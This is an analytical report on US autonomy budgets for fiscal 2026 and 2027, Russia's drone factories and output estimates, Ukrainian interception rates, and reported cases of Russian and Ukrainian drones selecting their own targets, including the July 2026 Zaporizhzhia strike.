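Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that the request was the Pentagon's first to present autonomy as a separate category. Aircraft accounted for $9.4 billion, surface vessels for $1.7 billion, underwater systems for $734 million and ground systems for $210 million. The category includes remotely operated vehicles as well as autonomous ones, and the vehicles need not be armed, so the total does not measure spending on autonomous weapons.

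It is also hard to establish how much of the $13.4 billion Congress approved. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, explains that the money was spread across hundreds of items. Calculating the approved total would mean tracing each item through the final law and deciding how much of it still counted as autonomy.

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics", which means supplying troops while an enemy tries to stop the deliveries. That is four times the previous year's figure, although the categories do not match exactly. A further $21 billion would go to munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the Air Force's wingmen. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) rounds the total to $75 billion.

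Most of the money would go through DAWG. Its budget could grow more than 240-fold, but part of the increase seems to be a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all unmanned efforts, including maintenance and training. DAWG would therefore receive money for work that other parts of the Pentagon previously funded, as well as for new drones.

### What Congress has approved

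The Pentagon put DAWG's money in the part of its request least likely to pass. It asked for $1.15 trillion through the normal annual bills and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) lists DAWG's $54.6 billion as the largest single loss if Congress does not approve the reconciliation money.

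By August none of the committees' bills included the $350 billion, and several Republican lawmakers doubted it had enough support. Republicans were working on a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions and cover other costs of the Iran war. On 23 November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Almost two months into the fiscal year, Congress also had not settled the annual defence budget.

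In the annual bills, the House Appropriations Committee would give DAWG $1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems.

| Item | Amount | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested |
| Autonomy, drones and contested logistics, fiscal 2027 | $53.6 billion | Requested |
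| DAWG, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027 | Up to $54.6 billion | Requested |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027, House bill | $1 billion | Committee proposal |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027, Senate bill | An additional $3 billion | Committee proposal |

The Senate's $3 billion would be more than 13 times what DAWG received in 2026, but only about 5 percent of the request. The US also spends money on drones through the armed services' own programmes, and the Senate committee spread its additions among them. If Congress passes a stopgap law instead, funding for existing programmes would normally stay near the previous year's level, which for DAWG is about $226 million a year.

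Michael has said that without the reconciliation money, the Pentagon may have to make "tradeoffs" over low-cost autonomous technology, according to Defense Daily. The officials who described a gap with China may have hoped to persuade Congress to pay for closing it, but by early December the bills, still in draft, included only a small part of the money.

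## Russia's drone factories

The officials who told The New York Times that Russia was ahead in building facilities for advanced drones did not name a factory or explain what counted as advanced. The claim makes more sense if it refers to long-range attack drones, which Russia builds by the thousand every month, mostly at one site. The officials probably did not mean drone wingmen, because Russia's nearest equivalent, the stealthy S-70 Okhotnik, existed only as a handful of prototypes when a Russian fighter shot one down over Ukraine in October 2024.

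### From Iranian drones to the Geran series

That site is Alabuga (or Yelabuga), an industrial zone in Tatarstan about 1,000 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border. In 2022 Russia was short of attack drones and turned to Iran for the Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that can fly more than 2,000 kilometres and explodes when it hits its target. According to leaked documents cited in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology*, Iran first asked for $375,000 per drone, then agreed to $193,000 each if Russia bought 6,000, or about $1.16 billion in all. The service believes this was far more than the drones cost to make, which gave Russia a good reason to build its own.

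CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) describes a Russian plan to obtain about 6,000 Shahed-136 drones by August 2025. Russia calls its version the Geran-2. Iran would deliver 600 complete drones. The Alabuga factory would then build about 1,300 using its own airframes, followed by about 4,000 using its own airframes and major components. By July 2023, Iran had delivered its 600 and Alabuga had assembled another 300.

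The factory began in two halls that were under construction for another purpose before the invasion. By early 2026 CSIS had counted 17 facilities with up to 116 buildings, including housing for about 20,000 workers. The zone has continued to grow. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026) cites Radio Liberty's comparison of satellite images from May 2025 and May 2026, and *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reported further construction in September. But the zone's growth is a poor measure of drone production, because CSIS links only about 15 percent of the zone's facilities to drones.

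Alabuga now also makes jet-powered drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, which can fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour. An earlier jet model, the Geran-3, is already out of production, according to *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026).

### The makers of other drones

ZALA, a company in Izhevsk, makes the Lancet, a loitering munition. This type of drone circles over an area, then destroys itself by diving on a target. Russia uses the Lancet near the front against artillery, radars and air-defence launchers. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the US Army War College, puts its cost at $30,000 to $35,000 and reports that open-source trackers had documented about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets. Trackers depend heavily on videos that Russian units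 choose to release, and units have little reason to release their misses, so the strike count is a rough minimum for the number of Lancets used, and the hit rate is probably too high.

Kupol, also in Izhevsk, makes the Garpiya-A1, another long-range drone derived from the Shahed. Kupol made 2,000 of them in 2024 and planned to make more than 6,000 in 2025, according to company documents obtained by Reuters and described in Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help*.

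Many more companies make first-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that operators steer through video goggles. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, one Moscow company has bought stakes in nearly every manufacturer whose drones Russian forces use in Ukraine. The state is also adding centres for drone production and development. Putin said in January 2025 that Russia had 15 and planned 48 within ten years, Janes reported. These centres also serve civilian aviation, so their number does not show how many weapons Russia can make.

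### How many drones Russia makes

Most of the recent figures come from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate. In August 2026 it estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month. According to RBC-Ukraine, HUR also said Russia planned to make 11,000 strike drones of all kinds that month. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* cites a later report from RBC-Ukraine that put jet-drone production at only 2,000 a month. *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), from the US Army's CRINK Alliance Project, cites an ISW estimate for small drones.

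| Type of drone | Period | Output | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed types and decoys | Mid-2025 | Over 5,000 a month, including 2,700 Geran-2s | HUR |
| Shahed types at Alabuga | Early 2026 | Over 5,500 a month | Unnamed reports cited by CSIS |
| Geran-4 and Geran-5 | August 2026 | About 3,000 a month | HUR |
| Geran-4 and Geran-5 | October 2026 | 2,000 a month | RBC-Ukraine |
| All strike drones | August 2026 | 11,000 planned for the month | HUR |
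| Garpiya-A1 | 2024 | 2,000 | Kupol's documents |
| Garpiya-A1 | 2025 | Over 6,000 planned | Kupol's documents |
| Lancet | To mid-2024 | About 2,800 recorded strikes; output unknown | Open-source trackers |
| Small tactical drones | 2025 | Up to 2 million | ISW |

HUR publishes its estimates without the evidence behind them. It may have good sources, since President Volodymyr Zelensky said in September that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained internal Russian documents on weapons production. But Ukraine needs its allies to send air defences, so it has some reason to stress the threat.

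The estimates are hard to reconcile. UNN's *Производство реактивных «шахедов» в рф превысило выпуск обычных «Гераней-2»* (2026) reports that Russia was making more jet drones than Geran-2s. If it was making 3,000 jet drones and fewer than 3,000 Geran-2s a month, more than 5,000 of the 11,000 drones planned for August must have been other types. The 11,000 may include many cheap drones with little or no explosive. Ukraine's estimate of 36,000 Gerans a year averages 3,000 a month, which is the number HUR gave for jet drones alone.

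Outside researchers can check such claims using satellite images, among other methods. These images show new buildings and busy car parks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed 136 Drone Factory* describes a winter image in which the two main halls at Alabuga had much less snow on their roofs than the buildings around them. A warm roof suggests that people are working underneath, but CSIS warns that images alone cannot confirm production rates.

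Launch counts give a firmer minimum estimate, because Russia cannot launch more drones than it has built or bought. *Imagery Update* (Albright and Faragasso, 2024) used them to assess Alabuga's output. The method works best over many months, since a factory can run at full speed while the air force stores the drones.

Serial numbers on wreckage can also help investigators estimate production, as they helped statisticians estimate German tank production in the Second World War. If investigators recover nine drones from a series that starts at 1, and the highest number is 900, the standard estimate is 900 + 900/9 − 1, or 999 drones. A manufacturer can spoil the calculation by skipping numbers.

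Researchers can also estimate drone output from the supply of materials. Meduza's *Documents from Russia's state nuclear corporation show plans to expand output* (2026) summarises a Politico investigation into a carbon-fibre plant at Alabuga. A planned new line there would produce 500 tonnes a year, enough for about 28,000 airframes at roughly 18 kilograms each. This is an estimate of what that line could support, and a shortage of engines or warheads could keep the number of finished drones much lower.

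Some forecasts are inconsistent with these estimates. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited an estimate of 80,000 Russian jet drones by December 2026. The Ukrainian site LB.ua compared that figure with HUR's data. At 3,000 a month, Russia would need more than two years to make that many.

### Workers, parts and redesign

Alabuga recruited many of its first workers through a technical college in the zone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) reports that students start factory work in their first year and divide their days between work and study. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's 'largest and most secret' drone factory showcased in Kremlin-media propaganda video* reports that Russian military television filmed teenagers assembling Geran-2s, in a film that describes the plant as the largest of its kind in the world.

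The zone also recruits abroad. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga SEZ Foreign Outreach and Student Exploitation* (2024) found that recruiters did not tell applicants they might be making Shaheds. When they mentioned drones at all, they described a small reconnaissance model that the zone advertised for civilian use. HUR said in November 2025 that Russia planned to bring in 12,000 North Koreans to work shifts of at least 12 hours for about $2.50 an hour. CSIS saw enough new housing for that many workers in satellite images, but the images cannot show who lives there.

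China supplies many of the parts. The Garpiya uses a Chinese engine, and both the Gerans and the small drones contain Chinese components. Meduza's *China secretly supplied 46 tons of drone-production materials to Russia* (2026) reports that in 2026 a Chinese state company sent Alabuga's carbon-fibre plant 46 tonnes of polyacrylonitrile, the raw material for the fibre, under a customs code for civilian goods. An expert cited in hromadske's *Chinese state firm supplied key material for Russian attack drones, documents show* thought this was enough for up to 1,300 drones, or about 35 kilograms each. Polyacrylonitrile loses roughly half its weight when it becomes carbon fibre, so the 35-kilogram figure is consistent with the estimate of 18 kilograms of fibre per airframe.

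More advanced electronics come from further away. Ruzic reports that Lancets have used smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers that can run image-recognition software on board. Russia did not have to make the chips itself, but it relied on continued smuggling to get them.

Russian engineers have also redesigned drones in response to losses. Ruzic says ZALA's engineers respond within weeks when operators report problems such as short range or poor communications, and cites upgrades to the Lancet's antennas, warhead and video link. The change at Alabuga was larger and required a new airframe and engine. Ukraine had learned to bring down the slow Geran-2 with cheap interceptor drones, so Russia moved towards jets, which leave defenders less time. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* puts the time from experimental jets to production on this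 scale at about two and a half years.

### From the factory to the target in October 2026

Russia launched 6,473 Shahed drones in October, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them, so 1,614 got through. It stopped 66 percent of the jet-powered drones and 89 percent of the propeller-driven ones.

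The announcement does not state how many of the drones were jets, but the other figures are enough to calculate it. If *J* is the number of jets, then 34 percent of *J* plus 11 percent of the remaining drones must equal 1,614:

0.34*J* + 0.11(6,473 − *J*) = 1,614

This gives about 3,920 jets, although rounding in the published percentages could move the answer by more than 100.

| October 2026 | Jets | Propeller-driven | Total |
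|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | about 3,920 | about 2,550 | 6,473 |
| Destroyed | about 2,590 | about 2,270 | 4,859 |
| Got through | about 1,330 | about 280 | 1,614 |

Jets made up about 60 percent of the launches but more than 80 percent of the drones that got through.

Russia launched more jet-powered drones in October than it could build in a month under either estimate, so it must have used some from earlier months. Myronyshena (2026), in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*, gives about 530 jet launches in August and 2,730 in September. October's launches bring the three-month total to about 7,180. At 3,000 a month, Russia would have built 9,000 in that time and had 1,820 left over. At 2,000 a month, it would have built 6,000 and needed at least 1,180 in storage at the start of August. Either is possible, because Critical Threats concludes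 in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 2, 2026* (2026) that Russia built up its stocks over the summer.

Some drones that get through still crash or miss their targets, and the Ukrainian figures do not include a hit rate. If three-quarters of the 1,614 that got through hit their targets, that would be about 1,210 hits, or 19 percent of the drones launched. The true share could be lower. The Ukrainian Air Force's separate count for October lists 6,158 launches and 5,169 interceptions, which leaves only 989 drones that got through. Critical Threats could not explain the difference between the two counts.

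Ukraine has since become better at stopping jet-powered Shaheds. It intercepted about 55 percent of them in September and 66 percent in October. In one week of late November it shot down 77 percent, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). In early December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said it was shooting down at least 80 percent of them and 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

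If Russia launched 3,000 jet-powered drones, 1,350 would get through at September's rate but only 600 at December's. It would have to launch 6,750 at December's rate to get 1,350 through. The jet engine gave Russia an advantage, but Ukraine eliminated more than half of it within about three months.

The defence is expensive, however. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters shoot down 40 percent of the jets and that Ukraine has trouble obtaining enough air-to-air missiles for them. Large numbers of drones can therefore work even when most of them fail. According to *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026), HUR describes Russia's order of more than 100,000 drones for 2026 as a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences.

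### Attacks on the factories and foreign supplies

Ukraine has attacked Alabuga, with little visible effect. Satellite images taken after a strike in April 2025 showed one crater and minimal damage, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga April 2025 Post Attack Analysis and Defensive Site Identification*. The site is far from Ukraine, and Russia has hung metal netting over the roofs of the main halls. Ukraine also has other priorities for its long-range drones. In November 2026, nearly half of its recorded strikes deep inside Russia targeted the oil and gas industry, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026). Such strikes could eventually hurt drone production by reducing its funding.

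Sanctions have made production harder without stopping it. Kupol was under sanctions when it planned to triple output of the Garpiya, as was the carbon-fibre plant when it planned its new line. Ruzic acknowledges that interrupted supplies of Western parts force Russian manufacturers to find workarounds and accept lower quality.

Russia is trying to make more of the materials itself. The planned carbon-fibre line is meant partly to replace imports, according to Vlasti.net's summary of the Politico investigation. Construction should finish in 2027, and the line is due to reach its full output of 500 tonnes a year by 2029. A subsidiary of the same state nuclear company, Rosatom, is developing batteries for FPV drones, but The Insider's *Drone power* found that the subsidiary relies on Chinese and Korean materials. Russia would therefore depend on imported battery materials instead of finished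 batteries. China could still disrupt Russian drone production, but it has shown little sign of wanting to.

### Comparing Russia with Ukraine and the United States

The officials compared Russia only with the United States, and they were probably right about long-range attack drones. The US has its own copy of the Shahed, called LUCAS, but in an earlier article cited in *Russia Is Expanding Its Long Range Strike Drone Network*, TWZ urged the US to start building tens of thousands of such copies. Russia already produces Shahed-type drones on that scale.

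Russia does not clearly lead Ukraine. The Russian defence ministry said it shot down about 15,800 Ukrainian drones in November 2026 and more than 122,000 since the start of the year (Kommersant, *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов*, 2026). Owl Insight counted 6,421 Russian drones launched at Ukraine in November's night attacks (*Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, 2026). The ministry may exaggerate, and its count may include smaller drones, but its November figure would have to be too high by a factor of more than two for Russia to be ahead.

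Ukraine also leads Russia in small attack drone production. ISW estimated Russia's output at up to 2 million in 2025, while the Pentagon's Travis Metz expected Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million in 2026. Russia may have increased its output since. Both countries are far ahead of the US Drone Dominance programme.

### Whether scale is an AI advantage

Ruzic makes the strongest case that Russia's drone production helps its military AI. He argues that sanctions and the pressure of war led Russia to value speed, low cost and results in combat over careful testing. Each Lancet strike produces information for the next production run, and new versions reach the front while a Western programme would still be settling its requirements. Because Russia has thousands of cheap drones, engineers can try out software that sometimes fails. A large supply of combat video can also help train software to recognise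 vehicles under camouflage or in bad weather.

This argument works best for the Lancet, which has a camera and a video link and has gained some ability to find targets by itself. It is much weaker for the Gerans, which make up most of Alabuga's output. A typical Geran flies to coordinates that a person entered before launch. If it has no link to an operator, its makers learn little beyond whether it arrived. Some newer Gerans carry more capable computers, and the US Army's report describes a jet-powered Shahed, found in 2025, that could navigate by itself despite jamming. But the public production figures don't distinguish these drones from simpler ones, so 3,000 jets a month doesn't necessarily mean 3,000 AI weapons.

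The interception rates also suggest that AI has not been the main reason for Russia's recent success. The drones that got through most often in autumn 2026 benefited from their speed. Launching more drones would have put more pressure on Ukrainian air defences even if every drone had followed a fixed route.

Ruzic also compares two unlike weapons, the $30,000 Lancet and the American MQ-9 Reaper, which costs more than $30 million. A Reaper can watch an area for many hours and return to base, while a Lancet flies only once. The comparison shows that Russia can afford to lose far more aircraft, but the same is true of any cheap weapon, with or without AI.

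Russia is weak in the research and hardware it needs to make fuller use of its combat data. The US Army's report says that sanctions, capital flight and the departure of many IT specialists have held back Russian AI, and that the military resists ideas from its lower ranks. The last point conflicts with Ruzic's account of engineers responding quickly to operators, although ZALA could be an exception within a slow system. Russia also relies on China for AI software as well as parts. In 2014 Russian planners set a goal of making 30 percent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025, according to The New York Times, and nothing public suggests they came close.

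Russia's drone factories could still give it an advantage in AI weapons later. Once a plant makes thousands of airframes a month, adding a camera and a small computer to each is easier than building the plant was. But Russia would need a computer for every drone. At 3,000 jet drones a month, that means 36,000 computers a year, which would be much harder to smuggle than the number needed for the Lancets.

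## Drones that pick their own targets in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine attack only what a person has chosen, but a few Russian and Ukrainian ones have reportedly searched for targets and struck them with no operator. Both armies have good reason to want more of these, because they rely heavily on drones and so on the radio links through which people fly them. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes.

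### Why jamming favours autonomy

A jammer drowns out a drone pilot's steering commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jammers are usually near what they protect, so a drone approaching its target flies towards the noise and away from its pilot.

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a pilot and a jammer are 10 kilometres apart and transmit with equal power, a drone halfway between them receives both signals at the same strength. When the drone is one kilometre from the jammer and nine from the pilot, the jammer's signal is 81 (9²) times as strong as the pilot's. The link is therefore most likely to fail just before the drone hits its target.

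One remedy for jamming is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jammers can't affect it, but CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* notes that the cable's weight reduces the drone's endurance and payload. Software that finishes the attack by itself weighs almost nothing. Maksym Savanevskyi, who explained this kind of guidance on LB.ua in October 2026, thinks it may make jamming less effective.

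Autonomy could also save pilots' lives. Kramer (2026) writes in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that pilots have become prime targets.

### From steering to searching

Developers have automated the work of a drone pilot in stages, and a drone may have some of these abilities without the others.

| Ability | What the software does | What a person still does |
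|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Steers to the target in the last part of the flight | Finds the target and locks the software onto it |
| Navigation without satellites | Works out the drone's position from the ground below | Chooses the destination |
| Target recognition | Marks objects of a certain class, such as trucks | Decides which to attack |
| Search and attack | Finds an object of that class and attacks it | Sets the class and the area before launch |

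Terminal guidance needs the least computing power because the software does not have to identify the target. The operator marks a patch of the image, and the software finds that patch in each new image and steers the drone to keep it in the centre.

Both sides also jam satellite navigation signals. A drone can instead navigate by map matching, which compares stored aerial pictures of its route with the view from its camera. This can bring the drone to a fixed point even if it cannot recognise a vehicle.

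Developers train a neural network to recognise targets using thousands of labelled pictures. A Ukrainian quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* says the software can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot may not have seen it. A pilot who attacks such a target is relying on the software's identification, though the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

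Letting a drone search for and attack targets without human approval requires little new technology. If its software can already mark a truck and steer towards a marked object, developers only have to remove the step where it waits for approval, so an army could make this change quickly.

### The Lancet and the Molniya

According to reports of upgrades to the Lancet, it can recognise targets in poor visibility and aim for weak points on a vehicle. Its manufacturer, ZALA, says Lancets have also hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the available footage looked like a human pilot's.

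A Lancet operator has described switching on a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. CSIS connects it with IRRA, a program on ZALA's civilian drones used to find faults in energy infrastructure and trace the edges of floods. The similar names make this plausible, though CSIS found no military document that mentions the program. The Lancet is semi-autonomous because people at a ground station usually select the target after a reconnaissance drone finds it. The Lancet then receives the target's coordinates and pictures.

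Terminal guidance has become common. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, has it. After the operator locks onto a target, the software tracks it as a moving object that stands out from its background, and can't distinguish a tank from a tractor. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, which have more advanced guidance.

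### The V2U

CSIS thinks Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon, a small drone called the V2U, in combat. The drone carries up to three kilograms of explosive and has a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. Its Nvidia Jetson Orin computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for detecting objects in images.

The V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. This is the best evidence that the drones pick their own targets, because nobody could have chosen a target for the later ones after launch. They might still have flown to points that someone set in advance, but a drone does not need object-detection software for that.

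An earlier incident is weaker evidence that the drones pick their own targets. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS sees this as the drones selecting a target autonomously as a group. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have ordered the change. CSIS also suggests, but cannot confirm, that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings.

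The V2U's American computer is typical of Russian drones. More than half of the AI-related components recovered from them come from companies based in the United States. Less than 9 percent come from China, though it supplies many of the drones' engines and materials.

### The July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer reports that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where it picked its own exact target, most likely propane tanks. It did not reach them because it failed to get round a building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

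Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives evidence that the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones that investigators examined had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas. Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain and code showing what kinds of objects the drone would attack.

The missing antennas are weak evidence on their own, because a Geran that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an operator either. The code is much stronger evidence, but the only public account of it is Ukrainian. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two of the recovered drones were Jetson Orins. The Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

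Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. CSIS had written earlier that the V2U caused civilian casualties, but "casualties" can include the injured.

People chose the petrol station, and the software chose which tank there to hit. Whether the drone was fully autonomous depends on whether the station or the tank counts as its target. The Pentagon's rule on "specific target groups" leaves a similar question open. Whichever counts as the target, nobody looked at the station just before the attack to see who was there.

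### Shaheds with AI

Ukrainian sources disagree about what the computer in an AI-equipped Shahed does. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov says the MS001 version uses thermal vision to identify targets without coordinates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. UNITED24 Media quotes an assessment that a Shahed with the same type of computer uses machine vision only for terminal targeting, much like the seeker in a guided missile. The computer could support either function, so finding one in the wreckage does not show which the drone used. Some Geran-2s also carry the computer, according to Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

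Russia has kept expanding its use of this technology. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contained a Jetson Orin. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that have an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, but that does not mean the drones over Kyiv did so.

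Kryzhanivska also describes recent daytime attacks by dozens of jet-powered drones, although these drones are more effective at night. Analysts think Russia is using the raids to train and calibrate autonomous systems. This would make sense for systems that rely on ordinary cameras, but daytime attacks also force Ukraine to keep its defences ready around the clock.

### Ukrainian systems

Ukraine may have used a fully autonomous weapon against people two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. According to a June 2026 report, Ukrainian forces tested ten drones in a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Tom's Hardware reported that Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, said the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed".

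The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers, but they had no video link, so any evidence of the deaths must have come from another source. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy described only one test, so even if his account is accurate, it doesn't show that Ukraine later used such drones regularly.

Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. By late August nobody had reported deaths from those tests. In his introduction to Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), Nick Turse describes a plan Ukraine reportedly considered to close Moscow's airports by sending around 1,000 autonomous drones a night, which would have used map matching to find their targets. Ukraine had not carried out the plan when Turse wrote, and he warned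 of the danger to passengers and airport staff even if the software worked perfectly.

Other Ukrainian projects keep a person involved. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) shows an operator at a test site flying a Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an AI drone from the company The Fourth Law. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* says that three drones on a Ukrainian night mission reportedly decided together when to strike, though they were flying towards a known Russian position.

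A Ukrainian developer is also building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need a person only for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. Introducing autonomy in interceptors first is less risky because few civilian aircraft fly over a war zone, while its roads may be full of civilian cars.

### What hit rates leave out

Russia's claimed hit rate of 77.7 percent for the Lancet combines attacks in which software steered the final approach with attacks in which a pilot did, so it does not show how much terminal guidance helps. A fair comparison of the two would require drones of the same type, similar targets and similar jamming.

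The amount of jamming can greatly change the result. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 20 early. Of the remaining 80, pilots hit the target with three-quarters of the drones that keep their link, and terminal guidance hits it with half of the rest.

| | Heavy jamming | Light jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Drones reaching the final approach | 80 | 80 |
| Drones losing their link there | 40 | 4 |
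| Hits by pilots | 30 | 57 |
| Extra hits from guidance | 20 | 2 |
| Hit rate without guidance | 30% | 57% |
| Hit rate with guidance | 50% | 59% |

The software works equally well in both columns. A manufacturer that tested it under heavy jamming could truthfully advertise two-thirds more hits, even though a unit that faced little jamming would see little improvement.

A hit rate also doesn't show whether the drone hit the right target. A drone that destroys a wooden decoy might count as a hit, especially if it sends back no video.

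### Decoys, wrong targets and bad weather

When a drone has only terminal guidance, a decoy has to fool the operator, who may notice that a "tank" has left no tracks in the mud. When the drone searches for and attacks targets itself, the decoy only has to fool a neural network, which may respond to features that a person would ignore.

The network can also mistake civilian objects for targets, and even a low error rate can produce many wrong targets. A drone might search an area with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. If its software recognises 90 percent of the trucks and mistakes 2 percent of the civilian vehicles for military trucks, it will mark 9 real targets and 20 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the marked targets would be civilian. Developers can make the software stricter, but it will then miss more of the real trucks.

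Bad weather affects both target recognition and navigation. Fog can hide a vehicle, and fresh snow can make the ground look different from the images stored for map matching. The Lancet's upgrades for poor visibility suggest that earlier versions worked less well in such conditions.

Supporters of AI weapons argue that they can be safer than artillery shells and unguided bombs, which cannot check what is below them. The comparison is reasonable when an army would otherwise have shelled the same place. But better recognition only protects civilians if the people who set the targets want to avoid harming civilians. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. The drone on 6 July would have exploded at the propane tanks if it had been more accurate.

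### How common autonomous attacks were in autumn 2026

Fully autonomous attacks still seemed to be rare. Meduza wrote in August that the two armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for locking onto targets that an operator had already chosen. McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September, in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she considered it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be on it within a few years. Kakissis reports that Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

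Nobody outside the two armies can count these attacks reliably. A drone may leave little wreckage, and each side has reason to publicise the other's autonomous weapons and say less about its own.

Ukraine's DELTA and Russia's Svod coordinate strikes by combining reports from many sensors. Both countries say a commander chooses from the options the software presents. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, says in Al Jazeera's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026) that it is impossible to find out how far this is true. She also says that commanders under time pressure often do what the software suggests.

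### Russia's earlier ambitions

In 2014, Russia set a goal of making 30 percent of its combat power autonomous by 2025. That effort suffered a setback in 2018, when an unmanned vehicle failed in a test in Syria. Russia's autonomous weapons now appear to be a few types of cheap drone.

The history of the Russian company Kronshtadt helps explain why progress was slow. In 2021 it presented the Grom, an unmanned combat aircraft that would command up to ten smaller drones. By 2024 the Grom was still in development, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used Kronshtadt's swarm technology in combat. The Molniya, by contrast, came from engineers and volunteers working in garages, and the state paid to expand production after it proved useful at the front.

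Russia has therefore made the most progress by giving simple drones one useful ability at a time. This approach could still lead to large numbers of autonomous weapons, since a Molniya with terminal guidance already has a camera and can steer by it.

### Sharing battlefield data

Palantir and other companies can use the battlefield data that Ukraine shares with them to train recognition software on real targets. Photographs from a parade or test range show clean vehicles in good light, while vehicles at the front may be under nets, covered in mud or half hidden by smoke.

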